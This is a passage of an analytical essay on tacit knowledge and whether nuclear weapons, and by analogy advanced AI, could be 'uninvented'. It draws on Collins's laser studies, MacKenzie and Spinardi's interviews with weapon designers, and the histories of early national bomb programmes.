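# The Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons and Whether AI Could Be Uninvented: Tacit Knowledge, Stored Knowledge and the Reversibility of Restraint

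## Tacit knowledge and how a technology can be lost

Politicians and scholars often say that nuclear weapons "cannot be uninvented". They mean that no treaty can take away the knowledge of how to make them, so somebody in a disarmed world could always build the bomb again. In November 1993 Viscount Cranborne, a British defence minister, told the House of Lords that "nuclear weapons cannot be dis-invented" and went on to conclude that Britain had to keep a minimum deterrent of its own (Hansard, 1993). Opponents of the weapons tend to concede the point. Ward Wilson, one of their better-known critics, calls it "absolutely true" in a clip from the Carnegie Council, but says it is irrelevant because technologies disappear all the time without anyone disinventing them.

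Both sides assume that once people have knowledge, it stays. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, trace this assumption to a traditional picture of science as impersonal, public, cumulative and the same everywhere. They doubted that picture and argued that some of what bomb designers know exists only in people and could die out with them. Similarly, if governments agreed to stop developing more capable AI systems, how easily anyone could start again would depend partly on how much of AI developers' know-how is stored in files and how much exists only in the developers themselves.

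### Knowing and telling

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people have put into words, symbols, diagrams or files, so others can store and copy it without meeting them. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has fully written down, and perhaps nobody could. People learn it by practice or by working alongside people who have it.

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," wrote Polanyi (1962) in *Tacit Knowing*, and his first example was riding a bicycle. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but may have no idea how they do it, or a mistaken one, and still ride perfectly well. Polanyi argued that a rider attends to the ride as a whole and relies on the small muscular movements that make it up without focusing on them. Turning full attention to those movements spoils the performance,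 much as a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball.

A written rule can be true and complete and still fail to give a person the skill it describes. Polanyi worked out such a rule for balancing on a bicycle. A rider who tips over by an angle *α* while moving at speed *v* must steer into the tilt along a curve whose radius *r* is proportional to *v*²/*α*. The rule is correct but useless to a learner. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes the British sociologist Harry Collins, who remarks that no human can ride by the formula, though a robot with much faster reactions might.

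Polanyi argued that instruction always leaves a gap, which the pupil closes by intelligent effort, and that a pupil who closes it has discovered something the teacher could not say. This was his answer to another objection, that people must be able to put their knowledge of cycling into words because they teach each other to cycle. He saw the same gap in medicine, where a textbook's list of symptoms is no use to students until they have learned to apply it at the bedside.

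### The TEA laser

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) looked for tacit knowledge among experimental physicists. He chose a case in which success was easy to recognise, because the laser they were building either produced a beam or didn't. The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser is a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory first ran in 1968, kept secret for two years and announced in early 1970. The equipment was small and cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

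In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Two were government laboratories and five were university physics departments. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain.

Nobody Collins spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, though several had tried and there was plenty to read. The first journal article appeared in June 1970, papers citing it followed at about thirteen a quarter, and some laboratories also had preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits and telephone calls or through someone going to work there for a time. One visit often wasn't enough, and failed attempts led to more visits and calls. Collins also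 heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

Decades later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave the clearest example of what physicists learned from the visits. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor connected to its top electrode. A physicist working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench, but the connecting lead would then be long and have too much inductance (a resistance to sudden changes in current) for the laser to fire. Physicists who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The diagram was accurate but didn't show that the length of this lead mattered, and in the early days the people who had drawn it did not necessarily know this themselves.

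Unnecessary precision could do as much harm as missing detail. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. A laboratory that took this seriously found the job impossible. Another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the struggling laboratory could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours.

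Some of the silence was deliberate, because the university groups were competing. Several physicists told Collins that they answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article always proves you have done something, but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

Collins was careful about how far he generalized from seven laboratories and one laser. He chose a new experimental field because tacit knowledge would be easy to see there, and he said that the field was untypical of science as a whole. He also didn't claim that no one could ever build the laser from publications. People could at least reinvent it without reading anything, since a British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. So the study supports only the conclusion that good documents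 were not enough for competent physicists at that time. It doesn't establish that the missing knowledge was impossible to write down, and Collins himself later wrote down what they had needed to know about the wire in a couple of sentences.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* contains a sharper objection, that the short wire may not have involved knowledge at all. If builders copied a short lead from an existing laser without any idea that its length mattered, then nobody knew that it mattered, even tacitly. The objection seems fair philosophically, but it matters less for the question of how a technology gets lost, which depends on whether newcomers can make the thing work from what has survived. A circuit diagram would not preserve the missing ingredient, whether it was knowledge or a lucky habit. A surviving laser would preserve the short wire, but anyone copying it would have to guess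 which of its features mattered. One British group told Collins that it had built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, but the copy failed and the group gave up.

The delay can be much longer than it was with the laser. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins followed a measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings after someone sets it vibrating. A Moscow group had reported a quality factor (a higher number means a longer ring) of up to 400 million, but for about twenty years no one outside Moscow got above roughly 50 million. Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian colleague visited Glasgow twice. In June 1999, at the end of another week of joint work, the Glasgow laboratory obtained the first comparably high reading in the West. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. Cold War distance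 and distrust of the Russian figures also contributed.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins later decided that his early work had treated several different things as one. His *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* summarises his mature account, which divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why nobody has written it down.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could share but don't, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or don't realize that the other person needs it. The physicists who answered questions but volunteered nothing were withholding this kind of knowledge, and Collins now thinks that much of what the TEA laser builders lacked was relational.

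Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, and balancing on a bicycle is the standard example. Scientists may be able to describe the mechanism, as Polanyi's formula does for cycling, but people still have to train their own nerves and muscles to balance.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals have it only by taking part in that community. Language is an example, since no single speaker decides what counts as correct English and usage keeps changing. Another is cycling in traffic, which the economics blog Knowledge Problem (2010) takes from Collins's book. Balancing on a bicycle relies on somatic tacit knowledge, but riding among other road users also requires understanding local customs, which differ from city to city.

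Collins holds that people could in principle make the first two kinds explicit, and that nobody can at present foresee how to do so for the third. The kinds usually turn up mixed together in one activity. A machine can do a good deal of a master baker's work, in his example, but deciding how much variation in the finished loaf is acceptable depends on what a community of bread eaters will put up with. (The same division is useful for asking what machine learning papers leave out.)

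The three kinds of tacit knowledge could also be lost in different ways, although this is an inference from Collins's scheme and he was not writing about lost technologies. Relational knowledge disappears through neglect or secrecy, but a determined effort to interview the people who hold it could save much of it. Somatic skill is lost when people stop practising, but a newcomer with the right equipment and enough patience can rebuild it. Collective knowledge looks the most fragile, because it needs a working community, which a few retired members with good memories can't replace.

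### How a skill dies out

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that explicit knowledge, once widely copied and stored, survives almost anything short of a social catastrophe. If one library burns, a thousand others may still hold the same book, and no one has to practice anything to keep it readable. Tacit knowledge can be lost even when all the documents survive, because skills decay in people who don't use them, and they disappear with the last practitioners if no younger generation has learned them.

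Their example is stone tools. People in the Paleolithic, or Old Stone Age, made blades and points by striking flakes off flint, a craft called knapping. The craft died out long ago in industrial societies, and no chain of teachers connects its old masters to the present. The tools themselves lasted very well. Some modern archaeologists have taught themselves to knap and believe they have recaptured the ancient skill.

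Modern knappers may have recovered the old technique or invented a new one that gives similar results. It is hard to tell which, because a finished tool is only partial evidence of how its maker's hands moved. The archaeologists also had no adequate instructions to copy, so they had to work the craft out afresh. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that recovering a lost skill may be slow and difficult, and need not be any easier than acquiring it was the first time.

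A technology is uninvented when so much tacit knowledge has been lost that people can recover the technology only by reinventing it, even though documents and artefacts survive. Reinventing it means recreating it through fresh trial and error rather than by following surviving instructions. An uninvented technology can therefore come back, as knapping arguably did, so the interesting question is how long its return takes.

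Reinventors have one advantage over inventors, which is that they know the technology is possible. A physicist told Collins that getting a helium–neon laser to work takes so much patience that nobody who hadn't heard of a working one would believe it could be done, but "once you know it will go you can do it". That knowledge is about as explicit as knowledge gets, and it would be extremely hard to lose.

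### Nuclear weapons in outline

A fission bomb, or atomic bomb, gets its energy from a chain reaction in which the nuclei of heavy atoms, usually uranium or plutonium, split and release neutrons that split more nuclei. A thermonuclear bomb, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and can be many times more powerful. A country that could not make a fission bomb therefore could not make a standard hydrogen bomb either.

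### Training a neural network

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. Training is the process of finding good values for these weights, and it requires data, code and compute.

For a language model the data are mostly text, cut into short fragments called tokens. The code specifies how the network turns an input into an output and how training should proceed. The weights start out as random numbers, so the network's first attempts to predict the next token are worthless. After each batch of text the code measures the error, *L*, and works out for every weight *w* whether raising or lowering it would have made the error smaller. It then moves each weight a little in the better direction:

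*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The code repeats this step an enormous number of times. Developers usually then train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks that a program or a person can score.

Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train and run a model, and the word also covers the chips that do it. A common rule of thumb is that the main stage of training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is why large training runs occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model takes only the weights, some code and far fewer chips.

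Data, code and weights are files that anyone who has them can copy exactly, while chips have to be manufactured. Training also involves many decisions, such as which data to throw away, how large to make the learning rate, and what to do when the error suddenly jumps during an expensive run. Developers have written down some of this knowledge and learn some of it on the job.

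## The uninvention thesis, premise by premise

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, claimed that if weapon designers stop work and train no successors, nuclear weapons will have been uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense". MacKenzie reprinted the article in the book *Knowing Machines* as *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. The two sociologists didn't number their premises, but the argument comes down to four of them and a conclusion:

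- P1: Making a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge.
- P2: That tacit knowledge lives in people, who pass it on only through shared practice.
- P3: If design and production stop for long enough (say, two generations), the tacit knowledge dies out.
- P4: Nothing else supplies it.
- Conclusion: Anyone who then wanted the weapon would have to reinvent it.

The uninvention thesis doesn't depend on keeping secrets. The American government published a general history of the wartime bomb project in 1945, and undergraduates at Princeton and MIT reportedly drafted roughly feasible designs from unclassified documents. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that much of the explicit knowledge is permanently public.

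Even people who think the bomb is here to stay sometimes talk of reinvention. A group of Harvard scholars compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire, and wrote that the knowledge of how to reinvent the weapons would remain even if every arsenal were destroyed. They assumed that this knowledge would survive intact. MacKenzie and Spinardi leave aside whether a long halt would be desirable or is likely.

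Their evidence for P1 and P2 comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, from interviews with later weapon designers, and from the trouble other countries had building their first bombs.

### Los Alamos, 1943 to 1945

By early 1943 physicists had the idea of an atomic bomb. In April the theorist Robert Serber gave five lectures on the relevant physics, in some quantitative detail, to the first recruits at the new Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. The laboratory is a rough test of P1 because its staff began with most of the nuclear physics they needed, and we can examine what they had to add before the first explosion in July 1945.

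Some Manhattan Project physicists expected designing the bomb to take little work. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, warned Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos, because the bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, wrote in May 1942 that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. That autumn the experimental physicist John Manley planned a laboratory for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries, and Oppenheimer enlarged the plans only slightly. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

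Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos instead of beside the reactors that produced it. But many jobs that had looked like simple practical matters also turned out to be hard. The simplest kind of bomb fires one piece of nuclear material into another, and the physicists assumed they could buy a suitable gun from the armed forces. No existing gun could fire the piece fast enough and still fit in an aircraft, so the laboratory had to design most of it.

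The worst shock came in the first half of 1944, when plutonium from reactors seemed to give off stray neutrons at a much higher rate than the tiny laboratory samples had. A gun-type bomb made from it would probably have fizzled, so the laboratory abandoned the plutonium gun in July, and Oppenheimer came close to resigning. The remaining option was implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides.

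Implosion required work in fields the physicists knew less well. According to an official history, their early work on it "suffered from being too formal and mathematical", and they got much of their physical feel for the problem from Geoffrey Taylor, a very experienced British specialist in fluid motion. Nobody had ever needed to shape high explosive so precisely. In eighteen months the laboratory received more than 20,000 explosive castings for test implosions and rejected many others. Manley had planned the laboratory along the lines of a big university physics department, but it became a large organisation of narrow specialists.

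It is less clear how much of this was tacit knowledge. The stray neutrons were a fact that anyone can now look up. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering might have filled many of the other gaps. They think the historical evidence is against this, but they call their conclusion tentative because historians of the project had not been looking for the difference between tacit and explicit knowledge. The jump from about forty people to 3,000 shows how badly some very good physicists underestimated the job, but not how much of what those 3,000 people learned remained unwritten afterwards. Later designers' accounts are better evidence of that.

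### The designers' account

Between 1989 and 1991 MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and its Californian rival, Livermore. To keep to unclassified matters, they asked how designers worked and avoided the features of particular weapons. They started with well-known figures and then followed up contacts, and they say the sample leans towards senior people.

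By the late 1980s much of the work had become routine, and some staff found it dull. Designers relied on large computer programs, called codes, that were typically 100,000 to a million lines long. The designers insisted that the explicit knowledge in these codes had not replaced tacit knowledge, because every code was an approximation and even the newest ones left out major pieces of physics. One interviewee thought that the codes explained 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50 percent.

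The designers therefore adjusted their codes to fit the results of past test explosions, and they did not use a new code until it could reproduce those results. Even so, they counted a prediction of a weapon's yield (the energy it releases) as "pretty good" if the actual figure came within 25 percent of it. Sometimes a code gave the right yield and nobody knew why. Tests were of limited help in explaining this, because they mostly gave one overall result and the explosion quickly destroyed nearby instruments. Several models might fit that result, and a designer could not know under what other conditions the wrong ones would fail.

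Designers filled this gap with what they called judgment, a sense of what would work and when to trust a code. They built it up over years of moving between theory, codes, production problems and test results. One of them tried to put all of it into a classified textbook but failed, saying the knowledge was "too dynamic".

Even someone with a background in the right areas of physics needed about five years to become a useful weapons designer and perhaps ten to finish training. By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another interviewee counted about seventy across the two laboratories and called them the "only ones who understand nuclear explosions".

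Younger designers learned by working with senior ones, who also checked their results. Colleagues intensively reviewed every design before it went into production. One designer told Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied Livermore, that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a full test. Some of the judgment therefore seems to have belonged to the group more than to any single member, so it looks partly collective in the terms Collins later adopted.

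### When two weapons count as the same

Factories needed unwritten skill too. Designers calculate with perfect spheres and cylinders, but a machinist always leaves small wobbles on the surface. In one step of making a cruise missile warhead, engineers tried several instruments for judging whether a metal surface was clean and found none as good as the human eye. Parts also got nicked and scratched. Discarding or fully testing every scratched part would have cost far too much, so the factories sent reports to the designers, who decided which defects mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 of these reports per weapon system every month.

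This is the background to MacKenzie and Spinardi's discussion of "sameness". If written instructions don't fully determine what a factory produces, two weapons built to one design may differ, and somebody has to judge whether the difference matters. Production-line weapons can differ from the laboratory's prototypes because the people assembling them lack the knowledge of those who made the prototypes. A batch made years later can differ because materials and workers have changed. Even a single weapon changes in storage as its materials decay and corrode.

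Much of the evidence here comes from managers at Livermore. In *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) told Congress that exact replication was impossible, especially for older weapons. Batches of material are never identical, suppliers go out of business, and new safety rules forbid old processes. They added that nobody has written a perfect specification, and that workers in the plants learn to fill the gaps.

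Their best examples were the W68 and W84 warheads. In both cases the measured yield fell short of what experienced designers had predicted from the production specifications, and the laboratory could not explain the shortfall even in hindsight. Miller and colleagues concluded that the specifications must have left out important details, though they couldn't say which ones. The laser builders had the same sort of problem with their short wire, but here the people who wrote the specifications were still around to look for the answer.

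The point applies to surviving hardware as well as documents. Engineers who copied a surviving warhead would face the same problem as the physicists who copied a working laser, and the old designers had settled such questions partly by judgment. But a weapon with a disappointing yield may still produce a nuclear explosion, so the W68 and W84 are good evidence that it is hard to make the same weapon twice, but much weaker evidence about how hard it is to make one that works at all.

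### Doubts about the witnesses

Many of these witnesses had something to gain. In the late 1980s members of Congress were pressing for tighter limits on nuclear tests, and designers who warned that their judgment would get worse without tests were also defending their own work. Miller was an associate director of Livermore, and the report to Congress ended by advising against further limits.

The report's origins make the conflict of interest fairly plain. Six members of Congress had asked Livermore's director to let Ray Kidder, who worked at the laboratory, study whether the stockpile needed test explosions. The director agreed, and arranged for Miller to write a separate report on the same issues. In *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, Kidder (1987) came to nearly the opposite view from Miller. He found the existing weapons robust enough that the country could have confidence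 in remade warheads without test explosions. Opponents of a test ban often cited the problems of fourteen earlier designs, but Kidder thought they had little if any relevance to the weapons of 1987.

MacKenzie and Spinardi raise the objection themselves and offer two replies. First, the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a test ban, including Kidder, did not deny that tacit knowledge plays a part. Second, the laboratories' computer specialists did not claim that codes were enough, although they had some reason to promote them, and several gave good grounds for thinking that they weren't.

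These replies are decent, but they show that tacit knowledge matters more clearly than they show how much. Kidder and Miller were arguing about test explosions. A reader could accept all of Kidder's findings and still believe that remaking a warhead takes years of practice, or could accept the need for practice and suspect that Miller exaggerated it. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, later added a similar point to the theory, arguing that people can in principle always dispute what tacit knowledge contains and how significant it is, and that their disagreements correspond to their interests.

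A more awkward fact for P1 is that all but the oldest interviewees had spent their careers on sophisticated weapons. The armed forces wanted as much explosive power as possible from a small, light device. This pushed designs "near the cliff", as some designers put it, where a slight change in conditions could make a weapon fail. Everyone involved agreed that such designs call for judgment. But one interviewee said that much of the physics of larger, more basic weapons is "quite forgiving". Even Miller and colleagues allowed that, with sustained effort, the United States could move to bigger, heavier weapons that relied less on testing.

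MacKenzie and Spinardi don't really rebut this. They concede that what they heard may not carry over to simpler weapons, and for those they rely on the history of other countries' first bombs. They also found that designers were more confident about calculating the second, thermonuclear stage of a hydrogen bomb than about the atomic bomb that sets it off. So tacit knowledge may be a bigger obstacle to building a first weapon than to improving on it.

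P2 is also open to doubt, because one designer's failure to write the textbook doesn't prove that nobody could write it. The reason given, that the knowledge was too dynamic, suggests the task was hard partly because the subject kept changing. It would stop changing once a programme had shut down. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge shifts as people systematise skills and build them into machines. P2 therefore seems safe as a description of how designers had passed on their judgment up to the early 1990s, but less safe as a claim about how much could be written down with a determined effort.

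### How fast the skill would fade

MacKenzie and Spinardi mention two generations only as an illustration, without calculating it. The figure is reasonable if what matters is the death of the last person with first-hand experience, because a designer who was thirty when work stopped might still be answering questions fifty years later.

Useful skill could fade much sooner. Miller and colleagues thought scientific judgment might atrophy in as little as three to five years without nuclear tests. They had an obvious motive for choosing a low number, but they also had a precedent in the US testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961.

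Older staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that during that pause, with no tests to check their codes against, people at the laboratories came to trust the codes more and more, particularly the younger ones once some of the veterans had left. After testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on one ingredient, and doubts immediately spread to many of the country's weapons. In three years the designers had become more confident in their calculations and worse at telling when those calculations were wrong, although they still knew how to make a bomb.

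The country also had only perhaps fifty to seventy experienced designers, so a decade of ordinary retirements without recruits would have removed a good part of the group. This probably makes P3 the least controversial premise, although it matters only if P1 and P2 are right about how hard the skill is to replace.

### Three concessions about P4

MacKenzie and Spinardi partly give up P4, starting with equipment. Some skills can be black-boxed, which means built into a machine or program that people without the skill can buy and use. At wartime Los Alamos, a group of women, many of them scientists' wives, spent weeks working through the arithmetic of implosion on mechanical calculators. By the mid-1990s, anyone could cheaply buy a computer as fast as those the weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s. MacKenzie and Spinardi agree that such purchases make the job easier, but they deny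 that equipment removes the need for skilled people. Their main evidence is Iraq, which had bought a great deal of foreign equipment by 1991 and still had no working weapon.

They then make three concessions. The first is that a reinventor would know that a bomb can be built. During the war, French, German and Soviet physicists were much less confident of this than their British and American colleagues, and their governments were reluctant to pay for something that might never work. A future government would not have that worry. It would also know which general approaches had succeeded, so it could concentrate on one from the start, whereas the Americans had to pursue several at once.

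Relevant skill also exists outside weapons programmes. Workers in the nuclear power industry learn to handle and machine nuclear materials. Reactor designers predict the behaviour of neutrons using much the same mixture of theory, experiment and computing as weapon designers do. The craft of shaping explosions has uses in mining and metalworking, and in anti-tank weapons. As long as these industries continue, so will a supply of people whom a new bomb programme would like to hire. (Curiously, MacKenzie and Spinardi knew of no historical evidence that experience with reactors had actually helped weapon designers in this way. They suggest that the two kinds of design had usually gone on at the same time in separate groups.)

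The concession about cruder weapons is probably the most damaging. Nearly every programme with a known history treated its first bomb as a step towards an advanced arsenal. Nuclear material was also so expensive to produce that nobody had a reason to skimp on design. A group that got hold of the material illicitly and didn't care much about reliability might build a crude weapon with far less skill.

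Experts disagreed about whether terrorists could build a nuclear weapon. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that they could make a crude but workable one with readily available equipment and knowledge. Teller called the secret garage-built bomb a myth. Taylor later joined several other specialists in a more cautious assessment, which still held that terrorists could do it but put more weight on the need for experts in several fields, including people with practical experience of the techniques. MacKenzie and Spinardi knew of nobody who had tried, so they felt unable to rule it out. They repeated the warning to newspaper readers in August 1995 in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

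With these concessions, the original conclusion only partly follows. A state that returned to the bomb after two generations would start from a better position than Los Alamos did in 1943. It would know that a bomb could be built, it could recruit reactor engineers and explosives specialists, and it might settle for a crude device. In the journal article, MacKenzie and Spinardi accordingly claimed only that renewed development would have "some of the characteristics of reinvention". In the newspaper they went further, calling the belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb "largely wrong". The journal's wording fits their evidence better. The amount of reinvention needed would also depend on the weapon, since a compact, reliable missile warhead would require a lot of lost judgment and a single crude device might require very little.

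### Accidental and deliberate uninvention

A country might lose the skill without deciding to give up the weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi call this accidental uninvention, and in 1995 they thought it quite plausible. American, British and Russian testing had stopped, a permanent ban was under discussion, and it was far from clear that the major nuclear states would order any new types of weapon in the foreseeable future. If they ordered none, their laboratories would become custodians of old designs. The old weapons would change as they aged, and each year fewer of the people judging those changes would have taken a design through to a nuclear test.

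Veterans of the laboratories shared this worry. In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and retired staff to discuss its future. One of them feared that there would be "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons", and said that without tests the United States should consider giving up its ability to design and certify nuclear weapons. The record of the meeting shows no disagreement. The suggestion is surprising to hear at the laboratory that built the first bomb, though it may have been partly a protest, since these people, too, valued testing.

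Accidental uninvention would differ from disarmament because countries would still have warheads and nuclear material, and would still want them, but would be less sure what the warheads would do.

MacKenzie and Spinardi propose that deliberate uninvention combine attention to tacit knowledge with control of materials and a change in what states see as their interests. Control of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs) was already the main barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, and they thought it urgently needed strengthening. But they complain that public policy had concentrated on materials alone, perhaps because materials are so concrete. Lost skill would also slow down anyone who tried to build the weapons again.

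On interests, MacKenzie and Spinardi borrow an idea from the sociology of technology called translation, in which inventors succeed by changing other people's goals and helping to create groups that want what a device can do. They argue that uninventing something must involve the same kind of work. They agree with the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky that nuclear weapons will stop spreading only if states come to believe they are safer without them, and they doubt that talking to governments will be enough to persuade them. They offer no plan for doing so, and in a newspaper article they described permanent disarmament as ultimately a political problem.

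Ritchie (2023) takes a similar but broader view in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*. "Unmaking" a nuclear weapons complex, as Ritchie calls it, involves unravelling a network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions. This includes letting tacit knowledge erode, changing how people talk about the weapons and setting up new forms of governance.

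## Copying and reinventing: how later states got the bomb

If documents were enough to make an atomic bomb, a state with the nuclear material, the published physics and a detailed description of a working weapon could have copied it quickly by following instructions. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, the state would have had to work out much of the craft afresh, and even a deliberate copy might have differed from the original. *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* tests these predictions against the history of later programmes, which provides a useful check on what the American designers said about their own work.

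Five countries had openly tested a bomb by 1964. These are the dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi give:

| Country | Programme began | First atomic test | Years taken | First thermonuclear test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | 1967 |

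No later country built a bomb as quickly as the Americans, who took three years even though they started without knowing whether one was possible. India and South Africa, which worked in secret, seem to have taken eight to ten years.

The starting dates are somewhat uncertain, because a programme can begin with a committee, a budget or a laboratory. A book review from the Carnegie Endowment (2013) says China took about five years to reach a test, presumably because it counts from a later start. The table still shows that nobody got a bomb in a few months by reading about one, but small differences between countries don't mean much.

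### The Soviet and British copies

Klaus Fuchs was a German refugee physicist who went to Los Alamos with the British mission. He worked closely on the plutonium bomb that the Americans tested in New Mexico and dropped on Nagasaki, and he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of it. In the second half of 1945 these papers reached Yuli Khariton, the leader of the Soviet bomb project, and a few trusted colleagues. Khariton and his colleagues were already working on their own design but decided it would be safer to copy the American one.

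Nobody from the Manhattan Project joined the Soviet team, so its work comes close to a pure test of explicit knowledge. Stalin gave the project enormous priority, but it still took four years. When Khariton asked for 70 people to staff the first weapons design centre, officials asked why he needed so many, and he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work", because his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Engineering gave them more trouble than physics. The scientists knew little about mass production, and in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer, General N. L. Dukhov, arrived as Khariton's deputy to take charge of engineering and production. The bomb's builders thought it differed only slightly from the American one.

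Khariton had an obvious motive for playing down what his team owed to a spy. But the size of the staff supports his account, as does the Soviet Union's need to build a whole atomic industry, which a diagram of a bomb could not provide. The papers did save the team from pursuing as many approaches at once as the Americans had.

More than twenty members of Britain's wartime mission had worked in various parts of Los Alamos, some in central roles. They had left the written records behind, as agreed, and American law ended the collaboration in 1946. So they compiled a working manual from memory, hoping it would let Britain duplicate the bomb "without all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs was particularly helpful because spying for the Soviet Union had given him an outstanding memory of the project and, unlike his colleagues, he had taken papers away with him.

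The veterans could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but they knew much less about how to make it. No group of twenty people had worked on everything, and the veterans could know what a finished part should be like without knowing how to produce it. In November 1944, British planners had expected fewer than 400 staff to cover both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952, the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons alone.

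The British bomb also stopped being a copy. The Americans had assembled theirs on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe to take off with a complete weapon and wanted to finish assembling it in the air. Then they worried that a chain reaction might start by accident during this assembly. William Penney, who led the project, reluctantly changed the central part of the design in September 1950, and the team changed it again the following year. They were still solving serious problems just before the test in October 1952.

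MacKenzie and Spinardi count this as evidence that copying is hard, which seems only partly right. The British changed the American design because they wanted to handle the weapon differently, not because they had tried to copy it exactly and failed. But once they had changed it, they could no longer rely on the fact that the original had worked, so they needed new calculations and trials.

Britain took a year longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb, even though it could draw on personal experience and the Soviet Union had only papers. This is a difficulty for the uninvention thesis, which holds that such experience matters a great deal. The delay was probably because other parts of the British government were slow to release skilled staff and Britain had fewer resources for producing plutonium. If so, priority and money can outweigh a good deal of tacit knowledge.

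### France, China and Pakistan

France and China seem to have designed their own bombs. Some French scientists had taken part in the Manhattan Project, but they had worked on producing nuclear materials, not on weapons. The French weapons project employed more than 750 people in 1957, not counting those producing plutonium, and that number tripled in two years.

The Soviet Union promised China a prototype bomb in 1957 and then broke the promise. It did supply a reactor, plans for a uranium plant and general training for thousands of nuclear engineers. But the Chinese remembered the visiting Soviet weapon designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When these experts went home in 1960, they left behind some shredded papers, which the Chinese managed to read and found useful. The programme eventually involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants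 who learned to look for and refine uranium. As in the other countries, practical engineering seems to have caused more trouble than gaps in knowledge of nuclear physics.

Pakistan, like the Soviet Union, reportedly worked from another country's design. American officials said China had given Pakistan the details of a bomb that the Chinese had successfully exploded in 1966. One official reportedly remarked that having a recipe doesn't mean "you can make a cake on the first try", and the Pakistanis still took several years to master the design.

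In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Dennis adds that in 1982 China reportedly gave Pakistan enough enriched uranium for two bombs. Dennis thinks this hardly sped Pakistan up. If the reports are true, this case is more telling than the Soviet one, because Pakistan would have had both a design and the material, and only the work of making the weapon could explain its delay. But the reports come from the press and unnamed officials, so they are weak evidence.

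### Buying the equipment

Later programmes could also buy things that earlier ones had to make. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that this "black-boxing" would make the job easier, and it is well advanced in other fields. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. Laboratories at first needed a technician with "golden hands" to get it to work, but now they buy a machine. Factories can now buy particle accelerators too, but in the 1930s physicists who wanted a cyclotron, an early type, often couldn't build one without a student of its inventor, Ernest Lawrence, despite all the papers Lawrence's group had published. Even Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimenter, brought in a graduate from Lawrence's university to be sure of success.

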